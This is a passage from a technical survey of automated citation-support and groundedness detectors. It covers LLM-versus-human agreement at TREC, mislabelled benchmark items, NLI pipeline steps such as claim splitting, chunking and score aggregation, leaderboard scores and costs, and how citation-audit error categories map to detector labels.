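| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessor in 31% of pairs and stricter in 13%. In the most common disagreement, the assessor labelled a sentence "no support" and GPT-4o labelled it "partial support". An editor who investigated only the sentences labelled "no support" would get about half as many from GPT-4o as from the assessors.

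Reducing the three labels to two improves agreement, but the result depends on whether partial support counts as a pass. If only full support passes, the two sides agree on 74% of pairs and kappa is 0.47. If partial support also passes, they agree on 75%, but kappa is only 0.37.

Thakur and colleagues found that both GPT-4o and the human assessors made mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial support" when the passage and the sentence shared a theme but the passage supported nothing in the sentence. Assessors sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. In other cases, assessors chose "full support" for statements that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they relied on their own knowledge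 of the topic.

To learn more about the disagreements, the researchers sampled 537 of them and gave them to another person, who labelled them from scratch.

| Condition | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Model's label shown | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The new judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor, which Thakur and colleagues see as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. But the sample contained only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor differed, so the new judge could match at most one of them on each pair. The kappas are therefore much lower than they would be for the whole set.

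One extra judge is also weak evidence of how other people would label the pairs. In this sample, the new judge labelled about half of the pairs "full support", while the assessors labelled nearly half "no support" and GPT-4o labelled about half "partial support". The judges seem to have had different standards, and another person might have agreed with the assessors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also labelled the pairs, agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors (kappas of 0.60 and −0.20 in the from-scratch condition). A second language model may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes rather than catch them.

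The results also allow a rough estimate of how often two people would agree on this task. Even in the best case, where the new judge accepted every label that GPT-4o and the assessors shared, the judge would have matched the assessors on only about 70% of the from-scratch pairs and GPT-4o on about 78%.

Despite their disagreements over single citations, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 competing systems similarly. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings match and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.79. Errors on single sentences partly average out over a whole system, so a judge that ranks systems well may still be unreliable at identifying whether a particular citation is wrong.

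The same pattern appeared a year later with another model. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared NIST assessors with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on 17 topics. Each system's score was the average over its citations, with 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The rankings again matched well, but the model gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did. The difference varied by system. One system scored 0.78 from the assessors and 0.82 from the model, while another scored 0.41 and 0.68. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's scores would therefore not make them match the assessors' scores.

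### Ambiguous and mislabelled benchmark items

Published benchmarks can contain labels that other people would reject. Seo and colleagues looked for such labels in 1,749 items from their 14 benchmarks, after removing statements that nobody could interpret in isolation.

They narrowed down the items in three steps:

1. Four language models judged whether each document supported its statement. The researchers kept the 40% of items on which at least one model contradicted the benchmark's label.
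2. Three further model judges examined the reasoning behind the contradicting verdict. The researchers kept an item only if all three judges approved, which left 344.
3. Two people assessed the reasoning for each remaining item and noted any debatable points. They spent about four minutes per item.

In the first round, the two people agreed on only 52.4% of the items. The researchers then reviewed 171 of the conflicting assessments to correct plain mistakes. Of the 1,749 items, they classed 159 (9.1%) as ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) as mislabelled. The model was wrong in the other 68.

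The most common source of ambiguity was missing or indirect information in the document (38%), followed by vague wording or words with several meanings (30%). Another 20% of the ambiguous items required outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" in a football report are Manchester United. The remaining items mostly involved numerical precision, such as whether a value of 1000.3 in the document supports a value of 1000 in the statement.

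The researchers corrected the mislabelled items, removed the ambiguous ones and tested the detectors again. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth:

| Detector | Macro F1 before | Rank before | Macro F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.760 | 1 | 0.860 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.734 | 2 | 0.812 | 5 |
| o1 | 0.727 | 3 | 0.854 | 2 |
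| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 0.708 | 4 | 0.829 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 0.697 | 5 | 0.817 | 4 |

The four detectors that changed places had scored within four points of each other, so doubtful labels on about 16% of the items were enough to reverse their order. A buyer who relied on the uncorrected ranking to choose a detector could easily have picked a weaker one.

The correction method also favoured some detectors. The researchers inspected a label only when a strong language model had contradicted it, so every correction moved a label towards a model's verdict. Wrong labels that matched all four models' verdicts stayed in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues excluded those four models from the comparison, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar judgments. The gain for large language models over MiniCheck may therefore come partly from the correction procedure.

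The same selection helps explain the strangely low scores on the ambiguous items. Scored against the original labels, o1 had a macro F1 of 0.094 and MiniCheck 0.309, although guessing would give about 0.5 on balanced labels. The researchers suspect that the benchmarks have different conventions for ambiguous cases. But an item could enter this set only if a strong model had contradicted its label, so similar models were almost certain to score badly.

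Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced the items and did not inspect every one by hand.

### Whether human agreement limits a detector's score

Researchers often treat agreement between human raters as the highest score a model can reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to argue against this. A small calculation shows why they are right. Suppose every citation is either right or wrong, each rater judges 80% of citations correctly, and the raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters would then agree on 68% of citations, but a model that was always right would agree with each rater on 80%.

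| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| One rater with another | 68% |
| One rater with the majority of three, including that rater | 84% |
| A perfect detector with one rater | 80% |
| A perfect detector with the majority of three | 90% |

The perfect detector scores well above 68%, the rate at which two raters agree, but it can't reach 100% because the majority label is wrong for 10% of citations. This limit is higher when several people contribute to each label.

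*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound for models by comparing simulated single raters with the combined human labels, but warns that models may exceed it. In the example, this bound corresponds to the 84% in the second row, which the perfect detector exceeds. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes accuracy against human labels from accuracy against the unknown true label, and uses agreement among annotators to bound the annotators' own accuracy.

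Low agreement causes another problem, because it can make good and bad detectors look alike. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model an expert who chooses the majority label with probability *p*. The expert's expected accuracy is then *p*. If *m* is the proportion of positive items, which here are the wrong citations, the expected F1 is:

F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

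When 17% of citations are wrong, an expert who matches the majority 90% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.75. This falls to 0.58 if the expert matches the majority 80% of the time, and to 0.34 at 60%. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin would get 0.25, so when experts are close to evenly split, a test can hardly distinguish an expert from someone guessing.

The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and three others took the test. The three had an average accuracy of 0.95 when the reference group was unanimous and 0.63 when it split three to two. Their F1 for detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, was 0.98 on the unanimous cases, more than 22 points ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. It fell to 0.72 on the split cases, slightly below that of the models. The models did hardly any better on the split cases than on the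 unanimous ones, but an average over all the cases would have hidden much of their weakness.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for items with high and low agreement. This would suit citation checks, but it requires several independent verdicts on each citation, so it can't be done with a corpus that records only the final reconciled label.

### Mistakes and borderline cases

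Raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because more than one verdict on the citation is reasonable. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, criticises the common practice of treating all this variation as noise, because doing so assumes every item has a single true label.

Checkers in the citation studies disagreed both because they made mistakes and because they interpreted claims differently. The assessor who missed the singers' ages made a mistake that a second look at the passage would correct. The annotators in the study by Sarol and colleagues also made avoidable errors, such as applying the priority rule for error types inconsistently. But two auditors who disagree about how literally to read a claim, such as the one about a long debate among psychiatrists, need a shared rule, because a second look won't resolve their disagreement.

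Seo's results suggest that borderline cases are common among doubtful labels. Of the 276 items whose labels the researchers rejected or found debatable, 58% were ambiguous and 42% were mislabelled. Models also disagreed more on the ambiguous items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 69% of them, compared with 85% of the others. But the researchers classed an item as ambiguous whenever their two annotators couldn't settle it, so some may just be difficult.

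Liu and colleagues conclude that their annotators' remaining disagreements were mostly genuine borderline cases. Their evidence is that a machine learning expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels in the smaller sample and 100% in the larger one. But the expert checked only labels on which the two annotators had agreed, so this is weak evidence about the cases on which they disagreed. The 83.3% figure also shows that two annotators can agree on a label that an expert rejects.

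A more direct test is to give the same rater the same citation again after some time. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends this for language tasks in general and notes that researchers rarely report it. In its experiments, annotators sometimes contradicted their earlier answers on all four tasks. If raters often change their own verdicts, some of the disagreement between them comes from carelessness or uncertainty. Raters who are each consistent but still disagree with one another are probably applying different standards, and averaging more verdicts won't show which standard is right.

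### Showing raters the model's label

At TREC 2024, agreement between GPT-4o and the assessors was 16 percentage points higher when the assessors could see the model's label. Seeing the label may have helped them notice evidence they would otherwise have missed, but it may also have led them to accept verdicts they would not have reached alone.

The study can't separate these effects because the two conditions used different topics, and the second set may have been easier. The re-judging doesn't separate them either, because it covered only the disagreements. If the model's label had led assessors to accept a wrong verdict, the pair would have counted as an agreement and the new judge would never have seen it.

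In the sampled cases where assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, the new judge supported the assessor 37% of the time and GPT-4o 52% of the time. An independent judge might have been expected to support most of the assessors' decisions, since someone who rejects a visible label presumably has a reason. Seeing the label evidently didn't make the assessors' remaining objections reliable, at least by this one person's standard.

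Seo's annotators worked under a similar influence. They assessed a model's argument that the existing label was wrong, after three other models had approved the argument. They classed 117 items as mislabelled, but they might have kept some of those labels if they had read only the document and statement.

A fair test would assign the same citations at random to raters who see the detector's verdict and raters who don't, then have other people judge the raters' labels without knowing which group produced them. Until someone does this for citation checks, labels from people who saw a detector's verdict are weak evidence of that detector's accuracy.

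## How an NLI-based detector reaches its verdict

An NLI model compares one short text with another, but a citation check begins with a whole paper and a whole source. Developers close this gap with a pipeline, which in its full form has six steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone.
3. Cut the source into chunks, or retrieve the passages most relevant to the claim.
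4. Score each pair of claim and chunk for entailment.
5. Combine the scores.
6. Compare the result with a threshold.

Few detectors use all six steps. An LLM judge that can fit the whole source in its context window doesn't need to split it into chunks, and many detectors check claims as originally written. Each step discards information that a human auditor would still have.

### Splitting the text into claims

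Most detectors treat each sentence as one claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the small detector of the same name, defines the task with a function *M* that takes a document *D* and a sentence *c*:

M(D, c) = 1 if D supports c, and 0 if it does not

A sentence can still contain several facts. One of the paper's examples summarises an interview about airlines: some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts, two about what the airlines argue and two about experts disagreeing with each argument. In the interview, however, the speaker who criticises the airlines accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. One of the four facts is therefore unsupported, which makes the whole sentence unsupported.

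Checking each fact separately would isolate this error, but it multiplies the number of checks. The biographies in one test set are only 110 to 150 words long and contain 26 to 41 facts each, so a detector that compares every fact with five documents makes 130 to 205 checks per biography. The MiniCheck team trained their model to check all the facts in a sentence together, and it matched GPT-4 without splitting sentences further. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *ETRACER* that automatic splitting also introduces errors and produces units that don't match the way people read.

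Splitting seems more useful when a claim runs over several sentences. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system, sold by their own company, that splits claims into parts and checks each part with more than one model. They used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets begun by the MiniCheck team, including one in which each claim is a whole news summary. On that dataset, the system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. The system did worse on claims from Wikipedia, where it accepted 71% of the supported claims and the component model alone accepted 88%. It often rejected a fair paraphrase or withheld approval over a trivial missing detail. The system also differs from the single model in other ways, such as its voting rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

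Splitting a sentence into separate claims discards the relations between them. "The drug lowers blood pressure and therefore prevents strokes" becomes two claims, and a source may support both without supporting the "therefore". Splitting can also remove hedges. If "the drug may have prevented strokes in one small trial" becomes "the drug prevented strokes", the detector tests a stronger claim than the author made and may flag a careful citation as an error.

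### Making each claim readable alone

A claim such as "He was 25 years old", an example from Rashkin and colleagues, needs a name and a date before a detector can check it. Researchers call adding such details decontextualisation.

The evidence that rewriting or splitting claims helps detectors is weak. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports that the MiniCheck team's tests showed little improvement from either. This is surprising, because many benchmark claims seem to need rewriting. Seo and colleagues had a language model judge statements from 14 benchmarks without showing it the source documents, and about 42% of the statements were filtered out as ambiguous or unverifiable.

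This is likely because the source often supplies the missing context. Many of these claims come from summaries, and the summarized document usually makes clear who "he" is. But a cited article doesn't explain what "this pain population" means in the paper that cites it, so rewriting may matter more for citations than these tests suggest.

A rewritten claim also replaces the surrounding paragraph with one interpretation of it. If that interpretation is wrong, the detector checks a claim the author never made, and no later step can reveal the mistake.

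### Chunks and retrieval

Many NLI models accept only a short premise. The original MiniCheck model takes about 500 tokens of the document at a time, so a detector that uses it has to split longer documents into chunks, usually at sentence boundaries. Newer models accept longer premises. According to its model card, Bespoke Labs' larger successor, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, needs chunking only for documents of more than 32,000 tokens, though a different chunk size may still improve performance. Most journal articles are shorter than 32,000 tokens.

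To measure the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran this 7B model twice on documents of more than 500 words, once with the full text and once with 500-token chunks. With chunks, the model returned "supported" 6% less often on average. It caught more unsupported claims but also rejected more supported ones.

To find the cause, they identified claims whose word pairs all appeared in the document but not all in one chunk. For these claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on eight of 11 datasets. The opposite change always occurred less than 5% of the time. A detector that works chunk by chunk therefore tends to reject claims whose evidence is spread across the document. Evidence is often spread this way in research articles, where the methods section describes the patients and the results section reports their outcomes.

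Retrieval narrows the text further. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, built a system that writes fact-checking articles from a set of evidence documents. It selects evidence as follows:

1. The system cuts the documents into chunks of two sentences, each overlapping the next by one sentence.
2. An embedding model converts the claim and the chunks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the system ranks the chunks by their similarity to the claim.
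3. A slower model reads the claim together with each of the best chunks and ranks them again.
4. A selection rule takes one chunk from each source before it allows a second from any of them.

Once a language model has written the article, an NLI model looks for factual sentences without a citation. If one of the retrieved chunks entails the sentence with enough confidence, the system attaches that source. It also removes a source when the sentence's other citations are enough to entail the sentence.

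After retrieval, the detector checks the claim against only the retrieved passages. A two-sentence chunk from the results section may support "the drug reduced strokes" even if the authors explain three pages later that the effect disappeared after they adjusted for age. Searching by similarity to the claim is a poor way to find such qualifications, because they may share few words with it. If the search misses the right passage, the detector returns "unsupported", just as it would for a real quotation error. Human annotators agree poorly on which sentences of a source are relevant to a claim, so an automatic search will probably miss some relevant passages too.

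### Scoring a pair

For each pair of chunk and claim, the NLI model returns three probabilities that add up to 1:

P(entailment) + P(neutral) + P(contradiction) = 1

An NLI model gives probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a support detector normally keeps only the entailment probability. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 for one source, and 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 for another. Both sources receive a support score of 0.20, although the first probably doesn't address the claim and the second probably contradicts it. The MiniCheck team merged neutral and contradiction into a single "unsupported" label before training because contradictions were rare in their benchmark. Chu and colleagues also found few contradictions. Their annotators compared 700 written answers with the documents cited in those answers, and marked 4,565 supporting sentence pairs but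 only 94 contradicting ones.

Even so, the missing distinction affects the people who use the results. Chu and colleagues asked 30 participants to decide whether to include sentences from an answer, given its sources. Some sentences had evidence both for and against them and should have been left out. Participants left these out 27.9% of the time with no highlighting, 23.4% with only supporting evidence highlighted, and 51.9% with both supporting and contradicting evidence highlighted. All the highlights came from human labels, so detector errors did not affect these figures.

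Scoring each pair in isolation also loses the connections between sentences. Chu and colleagues trained one model to process the whole answer and all its sources together, and another, with the same base model and training data, to process one pair at a time. Processing everything together raised F1 from 70.0 to 89.2 for contradicting pairs and from 72.3 to 75.6 for supporting pairs, and it took one pass per answer instead of about 73. Shuffling the source sentences lowered F1 for contradictions to 70.4, so much of that gain depended on sentence order.

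Annotators wrote nearly all the contradictions in this test to be contradictory, and the model may partly have learned to recognise such paragraphs. The 24 natural contradictions are better evidence, though there are few of them. The model that read everything together identified 18, and the pairwise version identified one.

Entailment scores also depend too much on shared wording. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their word pairs appeared in the document. In summaries and long answers, the five detectors they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the greatest overlap. The detectors also tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. Both tendencies are a concern for citations, because careful authors paraphrase findings, and a careless author can introduce an error by changing a single number in a copied sentence.

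### Combining the scores

The usual rule takes the highest entailment probability over the chunks *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on:

S(c) = max over k of P(entailment | dₖ, c)

A claim therefore passes if at least one chunk supports it. This suits ordinary citations, since an article may state its finding only once.

Take the claim "The drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes", and a source in three chunks. The scores below are invented.

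| | Whole claim | "The drug lowers blood pressure" | "The drug prevents strokes" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chunk 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Chunk 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Chunk 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Highest score | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the whole claim passes easily at 0.91. If the developer splits it into two parts, the verdict depends on how the detector combines their scores:

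Mean: (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.575, so the claim passes

Minimum: min(0.95, 0.20) = 0.20, so the claim fails

The whole-claim score is also inconsistent with the scores of the parts. A text that entails the full sentence must entail each half of it, so the whole can't be more probable than its less probable half. But NLI models aren't constrained to follow this rule, and they can give a whole sentence a high score when the chunk matches only most of it.

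Taking the minimum matches the strict definition of groundedness, which Godbole and Jia also apply to whole answers, but errors accumulate. If a detector correctly passes each supported part 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it passes a fully supported claim 81% of the time if the claim has four parts and 60% if it has ten. Taking the mean can hide a false part. Nine parts that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.05 have a mean of 0.86, so the more parts a claim has, the more easily a false one passes.

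A detector that takes the highest score over chunks is more likely to pass an unsupported claim as the source gets longer. If each irrelevant chunk has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold by accident, an unsupported claim has a 39% chance of passing against 50 independent chunks.

Taking the maximum also means that no chunk can count against the claim. If an article proposes a hypothesis in its introduction and rejects it in the discussion, the introduction may supply the top score. The order of the chunks doesn't affect the result, so the rule can't account for the rejection coming later.

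### Applying the threshold

Finally, the detector compares the combined score with a threshold to reach a verdict. The MiniCheck paper uses a threshold of 0.5 unless it specifies otherwise. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark's page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, explains that users can tune the threshold for each dataset, which improves results slightly, though large language models gain little. The best threshold for a particular use depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

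The verdict doesn't show how close the decision was, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "supported". It also doesn't show how strict the detector is, and detectors can differ greatly in strictness. On one dataset of answers to experts' questions, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones. The 7B MiniCheck model had nearly the reverse rates, so both models had the same average.

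### From the attribution standard to MiniCheck

These detectors are based on a standard written for human judges, which Rashkin and colleagues called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. Their annotators first decided whether a statement was interpretable, and then whether the source supported it. Researchers later used models to make the second decision, and Godbole and Jia call such a model an AutoAIS evaluator.

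TRUE (2022), SummaC (2022) and AlignScore (2023) led up to MiniCheck. Chu and colleagues explain that TRUE reduces the output to supported or unsupported, whereas SummaC and AlignScore combine many pairwise scores into one consistency score. None of the three therefore identifies which source sentence contradicts the claim.

The MiniCheck team concluded that the main obstacle was training data. Standard NLI datasets lacked claims that combine several facts, and real errors were too expensive to label in large numbers. They therefore trained on about 35,000 examples. They took 21,000 from ANLI, an existing NLI dataset, choosing ones that had fooled earlier models, and created the other 14,000 synthetically in two ways.

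In the first method, the researchers took a claim written by a person and had GPT-3.5 break it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For example, "The trial enrolled more women than men" might follow from "The trial enrolled 120 women" and "It enrolled 80 men". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others that each left one out. This produced pairs of almost identical documents in which only one supported the claim.

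In the second method, the researchers divided a real document into three chunks, and GPT-4 wrote a summary sentence for each. The researchers then deleted each chunk's sentences one at a time and checked which facts in its summary lost their support. They also compared each summary with the other two chunks, since a document may repeat a point in different words.

The resulting model had 770 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It matched GPT-4 on the benchmark of the time at one four-hundredth of the cost, and beat earlier specialised detectors by 4 to 10 percentage points. Bespoke Labs later produced the 7B version with synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open model, and it ranked first on the public leaderboard in 2024.

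In 2025, Seo and colleagues found that the 7B model still did poorly on claims that require several steps of reasoning, though it did well on ordinary ones. To build training data for such claims, they extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, asked a question about it, answered the question from another article, and combined the facts into a statement that requires both articles to verify. With this data added, their 8B model, ClearCheck, reached a macro F1 of 0.838 on the corrected benchmark, compared with 0.812 for MiniCheck. OpenAI's o1, a general model, reached 0.887 with nine worked examples in its prompt.

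### Scores and costs in 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact is now the standard public test of this task, with 29,320 claims in its test set. Its score for each dataset is balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

The leaderboard averages scores across the 11 datasets with equal weight, and guessing scores 50%. In 2026, the top five places went to decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The figures for these models below are from Hobbs and Hinson, who checked the leaderboard in November 2026. The older figures are from Director-AI's *Benchmarks*, a vendor's page.

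| Detector | Kind | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 27B | 79.5% |
| Clef | Decision model | 27B | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 27B | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | Not listed | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | Not listed | 78.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Fine-tuned verifier | 7B | 77.4% |
| FactCG-DeBERTa-L | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.4B | 77.2% |
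| GPT-4o | LLM judge | Not disclosed | 75.9% |

Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.5%, with a 95% confidence interval about two points wide. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), an independent test of Jev, reports an interval of the same width, from 77.6% to 79.6%. The order of the top five means little because the intervals are this wide. An unnamed frontier language model scored 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims, and Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 80.0% on the same sample.

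The best score has risen by only about two points since the 7B MiniCheck model led in 2024, although general language models improved much more in that time. One likely reason is doubtful labels, which Seo and colleagues found in many of the same datasets. The dataset of experts' questions may also limit the average, since the leading models all score between 59.0% and 60.6% on it, not far above guessing. Without that dataset, the average for nimble-v4-max would be 81.4%.

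Similar averages also conceal different mistakes. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave the same 495 claims from the benchmark's development set to Jev and to GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI:

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims passed | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

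The difference in balanced accuracy is well within the margin of error, but Jev marked 46 of the 198 unsupported claims as supported, while GPT-6 Astra marked 28. An editor trying to catch unsupported citations would notice the 18 additional misses. Jev's score here is about five points below its score on the full test set, so this small sample is better for comparing the two models than for measuring either one.

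At these prices, running the full test set would cost about $1.40 with Jev and $260 with GPT-6 Astra. In 2024, LLM-AggreFact reported a cost of up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. Small detectors have stayed cheap, while the most capable judges have become more expensive.

A developer can try to get the expensive model's accuracy at a lower cost by sending it only the claims the cheap model is unsure about. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports slightly exceeding GPT-6's accuracy this way at 41% of its cost, on 1,610 pairs from a wider range of judging tasks. Do Rosario and Atef also matched the frontier model at about a third of its cost, but sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well. So for groundedness checks, it isn't yet clear that the cheap model's confidence indicates which claims it gets wrong.

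Encoders, which convert text into numbers for classification and don't generate text, are smaller still. FactCG-DeBERTa-L, the encoder in the leaderboard table, nearly matches models many times its size, but other encoders do worse. *SIRIN* (2026) compares detectors on RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and descriptions written by language models. It uses AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Fine-tuned encoders scored 80 to 82 on answers to questions but 62 to 63 on summaries. A fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters scored 92 to 94 across the three kinds of text, while GPT-5.4-mini without fine-tuning scored 82 to 89.

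Encoders can look better on easier tasks. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) tested models on judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question, an easier task than judging whether it supports a claim. RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned encoder, was right 90.2% of the time on one dataset and 88.5% on another, compared with 95.5% and 98.1% for GPT-4o. The researchers say encoders can reduce computation by up to 1,000-fold, but in their figures RoBERTa-large uses about a fifteenth as much as Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model for which they give a number.

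These benchmarks consist mostly of short documents. Only 12% of the claims in the LLM-AggreFact test set have a source of 800 words or more, and a full research article is usually several times longer than that. Detectors do worse on the longer sources. One of Hobbs and Hinson's component models had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% for sources under 200 words and 74.7% for those of at least 800, though length may not explain the whole drop because the datasets in each group differ.

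## Matching audit categories to detector labels

Most detectors return two or three labels, but Sarol and colleagues sorted citations into eight categories. Anyone who tests a detector on audited citations has to map these categories to the detector's labels, and the mapping they choose affects the score. The table below covers the seven error categories. The middle columns give the label each error would get under the strictest reading of the definitions in NLI, a binary scheme and the TREC 2024 support scale. The last column gives the label that Sarol's team used to train a detector.

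| Audit category | NLI | Attributable? | Three-level support | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRADICT | Contradiction | No | None, or partial if another part of the claim holds | Refute |
| NOT_SUBSTANTIATE | Neutral | No | Partial or none | Refute |
| IRRELEVANT | Neutral | No | None | Not enough information |
| OVERSIMPLIFY | Usually neutral | No | Usually partial | Refute |
| MISQUOTE | Usually contradiction | No | Partial or none | Refute |
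| INDIRECT | Entailment | Yes | Full | Support |
| ETIQUETTE (unclear target) | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Refute |

The first three rows are major errors and the other four are minor, but no column separates the two groups. A major error can be neutral or a contradiction, and all three NLI labels appear among the minor errors.

### From eight labels to three

The detector was MultiVerS, a claim-verification model that returns "support", "refute" or "not enough information". The researchers trained it on these three labels because models in early experiments had struggled to tell the detailed error types apart. They labelled indirect citations "support", because these often reflect the source's content accurately, and irrelevant citations "not enough information". They labelled all other errors "refute".

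The resulting "refute" class has 901 citations, but the source contradicts the claim in only 92 of them. Another 38 misstate a number. The largest group is the 417 citations with an unclear target, for which the annotators had found no clear evidence passage. These sources can hardly refute the claims if readers can't tell what they were cited for. The researchers renamed the classes ACCURATE, NOT_ACCURATE and IRRELEVANT, which describes their contents better.

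The merging puts an ordinary NLI model at a disadvantage on this corpus. The 243 unsubstantiated claims and most of the 111 oversimplified ones are neutral by NLI's definitions. Even if a model applied those definitions perfectly, its labels would differ from the answer key on more than a quarter of the "refute" class, not counting the citations with an unclear target.

He and colleagues also reduced their labels to three, but they grouped errors by severity. They used "major error" for unrelated sources, claims that the source never discusses, misreported values and contradictions. They used "minor error" for overgeneralised and overstated claims, provided that the source clearly supported at least one part of the claim. A wrong number is a major error in their dataset but a minor one in the Sarol corpus. An overgeneralisation is a minor error in their dataset, but the three-label version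 of the Sarol corpus puts it in the same class as contradictions. A detector's scores on the two three-label tests therefore aren't comparable.

### Claims about the world and claims about the source

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a source reports that sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions in text, faces difficulties on Twitter. The citing author extends this to all online social media. The broader claim may well be true, but the source doesn't cover other platforms, so the strict NLI label is neutral.

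The label "refute" makes sense only if the sentence is read as a claim about the source. The statement "this paper found difficulties on all social media" is false, because the paper reported on one platform. An auditor reads a citation this way because the author cites the paper for a finding it doesn't contain. An NLI model receives only the claim about social media, and nothing marks it as a report of the paper's findings.

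This reading would also explain why unsubstantiated claims became "refute" in the Sarol corpus. But a claim that cites an irrelevant source misreports the source's findings just as much, and it is labeled "not enough information" instead. In this corpus, then, that label means the source is on a different topic from the claim, which has little to do with logical neutrality.

Liu and colleagues separate overgeneralisation from partial evidence by asking whether the passage is enough to judge the faulty part. In their view, a reader can see from the Twitter passage that "all social media" goes too far. If an author adds a second finding that the passage never mentions, the reader can't judge it from the passage. The rule is workable for annotators, but it depends on treating the passage as a full account of what the source covers.

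Whether an indirect citation passes depends on the same choice of reading. Suppose an author writes that Smith and colleagues found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%, but Smith's paper only cites someone else for the figure. The preprocessing step in *SemanticCite* removes the attribution and leaves "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". Smith's paper contains that statement, so the citation passes. He et al. instead rewrite each claim to begin with "The study". "The study found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" should fail, because the study made no such finding. Their method might therefore catch indirect citations that *SemanticCite* misses, but their dataset has no category for them, so their results can't show whether it does.

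Even a numeric error can be hard to match to a detector label. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real citation in which the author reports 32% loss to follow-up among patients waiting for HIV treatment. The evidence passage gives an average of 23% for "early mortality and loss to follow-up" across a region. They class this as a numeric error. But the two figures measure different things, so both could be correct, and a strict NLI label would be neutral. The passage also cites another paper for its figure, which makes the citation indirect.

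### What two or three labels leave out

Binary schemes merge the neutral and contradiction labels, so an editor can't tell from a flag what to do. If the source contradicts the claim, the author has to correct the sentence. If the source is irrelevant, the sentence may be fine and only need a different reference. Sarol and colleagues note that irrelevant citations can also be a sign of padding or misconduct.

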